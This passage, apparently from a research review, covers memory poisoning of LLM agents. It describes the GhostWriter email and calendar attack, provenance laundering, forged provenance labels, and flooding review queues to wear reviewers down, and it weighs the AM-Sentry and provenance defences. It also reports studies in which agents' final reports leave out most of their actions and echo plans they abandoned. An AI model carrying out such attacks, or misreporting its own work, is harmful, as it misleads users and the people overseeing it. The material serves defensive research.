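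Neither version noticeably reduced the agent's accuracy, perhaps because many of the dropped memories were irrelevant to the question. The two versions added 1.5% and 3.0% to the amount of text the models processed. An earlier version of the study attributed a loss of 4.4 percentage points to the judge at retrieval, but 2.9 of those points came from running that test on a different model. Small changes in usefulness, whether losses or gains, are easy to misattribute.

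### GhostWriter and AM-Sentry

Torres and colleagues combined a judge with information about an entry's source. They first built GhostWriter, an attack on assistants that handle email and calendars. The attacker may be a stranger or someone who works with the user, but has no access to the user's account or the agent's memory.

The attacker sends an email or calendar invitation containing a false claim, for example that a colleague has a new address. The agent stores the claim, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Other versions of the attack make the agent give wrong answers, disclose private information, secretly copy an outsider into messages, or exceed its authority.

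The researchers tested five existing memory designs: A-MEM, Mem0, Letta, MemoryOS and ExpeL. They ran each design on four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every agent first processed a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events. The researchers then ran 16 attack scenarios five times each.

On average, the agents in these tests stored about 98% of false claims and acted on about 60% after retrieval, as noted earlier. ExpeL acted on them least often, in 28% to 63% of cases depending on the model. Torres and colleagues attribute this to its memory of past tasks, which it treats as examples rather than facts. However, ExpeL followed an ordinary prompt injection 92% of the time, while most of the other agents almost always ignored the same injection.

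Each attack message had two versions, one that gave orders and one that politely described a false situation. PromptArmor, running on a ChatGPT model, detected 85% of the orders but only 6% of the polite descriptions. DataFilter detected neither version. This fits the finding by Dash and colleagues that defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

The researchers' own defence, AM-Sentry, checks entries before storage and can check them again at retrieval. It has three storage policies. Under the loosest, a judge decides only whether an entry seems useful. Under the middle policy, the judge gives four scores from 0 to 1: o for how well it can identify the origin, r for reliability, t for the type of entry, and u for future use. Fixed rules then calculate:

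usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

The system stores the entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1 and a fact has 0, so a fact's vulnerability is always zero, whoever sent it. The shop's 90-day note is a fact and would be essential if true, so u = 1. Even with a reliability score of zero, its usefulness would be 0.6, so the system would store it.

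The strictest policy scores each entry on seven points, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, how far to trust its source, and whether it contradicts other memories. A poor score on the first of these leads to rejection regardless of the others. A second judge then looks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first judge. At retrieval, an optional screen removes memories that are irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information, or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources.

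In Torres and colleagues' tests with polite messages, which were harder to detect, the middle policy still stored at least 70% of the false claims on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini. For these messages, the strictest policy reduced storage to an average of 15% on the three models other than Llama. Adding the retrieval screen reduced the average attack success rate to below 12%. Llama, the weakest judge, stored 77% of the false claims under the strictest policy, but the screen reduced the overall attack success rate to 20%. The 60% success rate without defences counts only attacks whose entries the agent retrieved, so the improvement over all attempts is somewhat smaller than it looks.

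The checks seem to make the agents only modestly less useful. The researchers tested how well the agents remembered the simulated week and whether they chose the right tools. For A-MEM, the strictest policy or the retrieval screen typically lowered the score for how closely its answers matched reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tool choice hardly changed, and on GPT-5.4-mini it generally improved as the policy became stricter. Usefulness fell more with Llama because it blocked many legitimate memories, and ExpeL also seemed to do worse under stricter policies.

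For a builder with a capable model, this trade-off is favourable. But a real assistant would handle far more than 32 events in a month, and the tests don't directly show how many legitimate entries the policy rejected. Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. They also tested only attackers who did not know about AM-Sentry, and accept that an informed attacker might get around it.

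### Rules based on provenance

A builder can also restrict what untrusted content can affect, regardless of its wording. This approach comes from information-flow control, an older computer security method. Software labels each piece of data with its source, passes the label on to anything derived from that data, and checks the label before a sensitive action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes two such designs for agents. CaMeL separates the steps an agent follows from the data it handles, which limits outside data's influence on those steps. Fides labels data for trustworthiness and confidentiality and enforces those labels as the agent works.

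Labels can be lost when information is kept in long-term memory. According to *MemLineage*, Fides erases its labels at the end of each run. *MemLineage* instead stores each label with its memory entry. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a gate that reads only records kept by the platform and compares the authority of the memories behind an action with the action's risk. If it isn't clear which of several memories supports the action, the gate uses the authority of the least trusted one. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) keeps untrusted candidate memories apart from trusted ones until the software, not the model, promotes them.

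*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) makes the most ambitious claims for this approach. It addresses laundering, in which untrusted content loses the signs of its origin. This can happen when an agent summarises a web page in its own words, when a trusted tool repeats an outsider's text, or when several untrusted entries appear to confirm one another.

Let D(x) be the level of trust that a defence gives to entry x, and let τ be any of these changes. The defence is malleable if, for some entry and some change:

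D(τ(x)) > D(x)

The attacker can raise an entry's trust without anyone trustworthy approving it. Louck's design prevents this by basing an entry's authority on the channel it arrived through. Content from outside has no authority to trigger a consequential action, and neither does any summary or tool result derived from it. Such an action can go ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the important detail or the user approves that exact action.

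In the shop, a summary of the customer's email would be as untrusted as the email itself. The agent could not use the 90-day note to justify a refund unless, for example, both the official policy database and a manager confirmed the note.

Louck tested the design on eight models with attacks involving payments, purchases, changed settings and data transfers. Laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing types of defence and never against the new design, even when the attacker knew how it worked. Legitimate tasks were unaffected, but the benchmark supplied trusted confirmation for legitimate actions that relied on outside information. A shop without a second source to confirm such actions would have to ask a person to do so.

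Louck also used a program to check the design's logic in a small model with three memory slots and up to two sessions. The program found no violation in any of the 3,270 states the model could reach. A further argument, worked out partly by hand, extends the result to memories of any size. These proofs assume the software labels every source correctly. In the SENTINEL tests, the attacker could write the label as well as the entry, and a simple provenance check accepted forged records marked as the agent's own.

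Labels are also hard to trace when content influences a decision without appearing in it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs such influence across sessions from an agent's records. On the paper's own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows from a source to an action, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its combined score on these two measures was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for Fides. NeuroTaint works offline, so it can help investigate a harmful action but not stop it.

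Researchers have mostly not measured how much provenance rules interfere with everyday use. *The Price of Safety* found that a provenance check blocked nothing in harmless conversations, but the data didn't record sources, so the check treated every message as coming from the user.

### Detection or separation

Supporters of detection think better checks can make agents safe enough to use. Wei and colleagues consider A-MemGuard practical for real deployments and expect such defences to improve with experience. Builders can add detection to an existing agent without redesigning it, the agent can still use outside information, and a good detector would protect the agent's advice as well as its actions.

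However, Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of memory is malicious, and neither SENTINEL nor AM-Sentry has been shown to withstand an informed attacker.

Supporters of separation object that a low average attack success rate gives no assurance, because attackers can try again. If a defence lets through 12% of attacks, ten independent attempts would have about a 72% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.88¹⁰). Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower. Louck goes further and argues that no defence is sound if it relies on content or on a lineage that laundering can change.

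This side also concedes some limits. Louck accepts that a fully compromised trusted tool is still dangerous, and that untrusted memories can still bias answers that don't lead to a consequential action. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* concedes that limiting trusted memory to structured entries may make it less expressive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) acknowledges that strict rules can stop agents from completing legitimate tasks, such as following outside documentation.

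The same paper describes "label explosion", in which labels accumulate until they no longer distinguish anything. Suppose 5% of the shop's records come from untrusted sources, and the agent summarises 50 records chosen at random. The chance that at least one is untrusted is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If each summary inherits the lowest trust level among its records, most summaries will be labelled untrusted. The paper suggests more permissive rules for authenticated sources, or labels that show how much each source contributed, but even a small contribution can contain a harmful false sentence.

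The case for separation is stronger for payments and other consequential actions, because its protection does not depend on recognising a lie. Detection can still be useful, since Louck's proof shows that laundering can defeat certain defences but not how often it will. A shop could require trusted confirmation before any refund that departs from its official policy and use detection to decide which notes to quarantine. The chat agent's answers about returns would still depend on detection. Neither approach can establish whether the shop has really changed its policy, which takes a reliable record or a person who knows. When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can fill that person's queue with honest entries.

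## Can human reviewers keep up with what is flagged?

Reviewers can keep up only if automated checks flag few legitimate memory entries. Even with a short queue, they may approve many harmful entries, because they can rarely tell from an entry's wording whether it is true.

### The size of the queue

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a company's agents propose 10,000 memory entries a day and 10 of these are poisoned. A check catches 90% of the poisoned entries and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. Reviewers then receive:

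10 × 0.9 = 9 poisoned entries

9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 honest entries

The queue holds about 209 entries, and roughly 1 in 23 is poisoned, or about nine in total. Reviewing every entry takes over ten hours at three minutes each. A tenth poisoned entry never reaches a reviewer.

| Honest entries wrongly flagged | Entries to review | Share poisoned | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 209 | 1 in 23 | 10.4 hours |
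| 1% | 109 | 1 in 12 | 5.4 hours |
| 0.2% | 29 | 1 in 3 | 1.4 hours |

The workload depends almost entirely on false alarms. A check that caught all ten poisoned entries would add only one item to the queue.

Rarer attacks make the reviewer's job harder. With one poisoned entry a day instead of ten, and a 2% false alarm rate, about 1 in 223 flagged entries would be poisoned. A reviewer who approved every flagged entry without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time.

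### An attack on the reviewers

OWASP lists reviewer overload as a separate threat, T10 (Overwhelming Human in the Loop). In one scenario, an attacker gives reviewers too many tasks, false deadlines and complicated decisions until they rush their approvals. In another, the attacker adds invented context to what reviewers see and hides important facts. In the third, inconsistencies gradually destroy reviewers' trust in the system, so they no longer know which decisions to believe.

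An attacker may be able to overload a memory queue using only email. If they send the shop 400 messages, each containing a harmless claim that looks suspicious enough for the check to flag, reviewers get another 20 hours of work. The attacker can include the note about 90-day returns among those messages.

The queue can also grow without an attacker, because agents that write twice as much need twice as much validation. OWASP acknowledges that its second validation under T5 has the same scaling limits.

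### Playbook 5

OWASP's remedies are in Playbook 5. They concern human review in general, but most of them suit a queue of memory entries.

The playbook tells builders to rank the queue by risk, using an AI-generated trust score. Suppose reviewers have three hours, enough to check 60 of the 209 entries. If they checked entries in random order, they would reach two or three of the nine poisoned ones. A perfect ranking would put all nine first, but a score based on suspicious wording would probably put the 90-day note near the end. Ranking by possible harm is safer because the shop knows in advance that a false refund policy costs more than a wrong date format.

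The next option is to approve low-risk items automatically and have people review only high-impact ones. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to do this for actions, in which one set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another approves safe ones, and a person decides the rest. Risk depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. Whether something can be undone is a misleading test for memory, because an entry is easy to delete but a payment made because of it may be hard to recover. A stored preference about where to send invoices should therefore count as high-risk, although most preferences don't.

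OWASP also recommends limiting notifications, which reduces interruptions but not the number of entries awaiting a decision. If the system sends only 50 notifications a day, the other 159 entries must wait, expire or go through unseen. A single daily list would interrupt reviewers less without hiding any entries. Similarly, balancing the workload doesn't reduce the total work. Three reviewers would each spend a manageable three and a half hours or so on the queue, but the company would still pay for more than ten hours.

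Playbook 5 also calls for short AI-written explanations to speed up decisions, and for logs of what reviewers decide. It calls for builders to flag risky outputs that a reviewer first denied and somebody later approved. In memory review, this could expose an attacker who rewords a rejected claim until a tired reviewer accepts it.

OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a separate guide to AI security, applies similar sorting to security incidents. Critical ones trigger automatic containment, serious ones go straight to a person, and the rest wait in a queue. OWASP advises builders to consider alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many alerts, when they set thresholds for warnings. Alert fatigue is a familiar problem among security analysts. OWASP gives no figures for how quickly it sets in, but studies of AI agents offer some indication.

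### How people review an agent's actions

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure had risen to 97% by August 2026. These high rates do not prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they look harder at larger and less frequent decisions.

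Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer with 209 memory entries to check would reach the 50th less than a quarter of the way through.

The comparison with memory is imperfect. The testers were working on somebody else's code in an artificial environment, and they had a task to finish, so a person whose job is to review entries might do better. That person might also do worse, because the command was obviously dangerous, while a false returns policy looks normal. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with automated review, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

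Some people skip review altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file problems involving agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. The study covers only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often approval prevents damage.

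Better information does help reviewers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 unpaid volunteers approved or denied an agent's actions. Many of the harmful requests looked acceptable unless the reviewer knew what had happened earlier. In one, the agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but the report contains raw data that the user wanted to keep private. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

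| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

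Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, first the exact details of the action and then the user's instructions and the log. The gain from organising that information better is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. On each of those two screens, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests that depended on a chain of several steps.

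These results apply to memory better than those of the coding experiment, because a poisoned entry also tends to look harmless without its history. If reviewers performed equally well on the queue of 209 entries, they would let through about two of the nine poisoned entries with the best screen and about five with the short description. With the best screen, they would also reject about 28 of the 200 honest entries. Real results could be worse, because half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, and people may pay less attention when harmful ones are rare.

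Reducing the number of prompts does not guarantee more careful decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven. A second group saw only ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven, and approved 46% of the unrequested ones.

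A third group set standing rules in advance but chose "ask me" for 81% of them. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That figure is not strictly comparable with those of the other groups, because each person's rules determined which actions they saw, and Yan assigned some later recruits directly to this group. Some of the actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport, so approving them was not always a mistake.

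### Trust in the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its output too little. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Are You Sure?*, with 303 participants who worked with compromised agents on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate. Three of the nine scenarios involved attacks on the agent's memory. Across all nine, only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, although 75.3% had said they felt confident about recognising AI risks. Technical experts often did worse, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content.

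The participants were trying to finish a task, and nobody had asked them to inspect memories. The 8.6% is therefore better evidence of whether a user would notice a false memory in use than of whether a reviewer would notice one with the entry on screen.

People can also check actively and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied a lot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a clearer display of an agent's work. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident but were not noticeably more accurate, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor reason to release a memory entry.

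Past approvals are a poor guide for the same reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. After enough consistent decisions, memorywire begins approving automatically, so if a reviewer had been approving without paying attention, it would turn those approvals into a permanent rule.

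### The agent's account of its own work

A reviewer with three minutes will often read a summary, and the agent that proposed the entry may have written it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of 5,851 real sessions. A typical report mentioned about one action in eleven. A model reconstructing the types of action from the report alone recovered about a fifth of the log.

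Any summary leaves things out, so these figures don't show that the reports were false. But reports were no less complete in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader could not use missing detail as a warning sign. When agents departed from their plans, their reports also tended to resemble the plan more closely. A summary of an agent's memory could likewise describe what the agent meant to record instead of what it stored.

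That study did not involve an attacker. An attacker who has influenced the shop's email agent might also influence its explanation, so that the reviewer reads "new returns policy, confirmed by the manager". Playbook 5 recommends AI-written summaries but does not specify that a different system should write them.

The ledger screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues avoids this by taking its facts from a separate record of the agent's actions. They warn that reviewers then have to trust the summary too, and they have not yet tested whether people notice when it is wrong. Anthropic's model reviewer goes further and never sees the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, but also makes it harder to tell where a detail came from. A memory reviewer needs that information, so the screen should show the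 original email and its sender, clearly marked as outside material, beside the exact entry.

Even the original email may not be enough, because a reviewer at a software company that runs the agent for several shops doesn't know whether one of them has changed its returns policy. The reviewer has to ask someone at the shop. If 20 of the 209 entries each need a 20-minute enquiry instead of a three-minute look, the day's work grows by more than five and a half hours.

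### Review by another model

Automated review costs less than human review. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Memory review raises the same difficulty because the reviewer has to decide whether a source had the authority to make a claim.

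Models can also accept an agent's claims too readily. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model compare 99 of the agents' claims with the logs, it accepted 66, while 36 passed a human check. They drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

Other set-ups produce too many objections. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), model reviewers without a record of the work wrongly flagged 39% of correct items and missed 1.4% of flawed ones. With a detailed record, they missed none but wrongly flagged 60%. According to the paper, with equal numbers of correct and flawed items, the record is worth including only if a miss does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. In a queue with 200 honest entries and nine poisoned ones, a miss would have to do over 300 times as much harm.

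The strongest argument for a second model is that it could filter entries before human review. Even with a 39% false alarm rate, it would cut the queue from 209 to about 87 entries while losing almost none of the poisoned ones, provided it did not make the same mistakes as the first check. OWASP accepts this supporting role but says automated analysers should not replace human oversight, and notes that a defensive agent can itself be attacked.

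### Review of a sample

A company could also let entries through and review a random sample. This keeps the workload fixed but gives little protection when bad entries are rare. In the example, one poisoned entry a day passes the check along with about 9,790 legitimate ones. Reviewing 100 of these at random would take five hours and have about a 1% chance of including the poisoned one.

Samples are more useful for measuring how well the rest of the system works. The company could add a few entries it knows are false to the review queue, much as Anthropic inserted a dangerous command, and count how many the reviewers approve. It would have to remove any approved test entries before an agent used them. The result would show whether reviewers need shorter shifts or better information.

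### Confirmation by the user

Asking the user costs the company almost nothing, and the user is the best authority on their own preferences. The main objection is that many users would approve without much thought, as the permission studies suggest. But a single user may see only a few such questions a week, and Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that people can be selective when a question seems important.

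The software itself also has to ask the user for confirmation, showing the exact entry and its source. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini, the user's ordinary "yes" to a friendly question was enough to store false facts. Confirmation does not work for shared memory if the user is the attacker, because the customer who invented the 90-day policy would confirm it.

### Not storing untrusted content

The remaining option is to follow Playbook 2 strictly and let only trusted sources write to lasting memory. This needs no reviewers, but the agent won't retain useful information it reads in untrusted sources.

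The loss may be smaller than it seems, because an agent can often reread an email or web page when it needs the information. Each rereading would risk prompt injection, but a false claim in the source would not spread through memory.

The rule can also vary with the subject, so that the shop stores what customers say about themselves but not what they say about its policy. Suppose 150 of the 209 flagged entries are policy claims from people with no authority to make them. Rejecting these automatically would leave 59 entries, or about three hours of review. If a policy has changed, the shop's staff can update the official entry.
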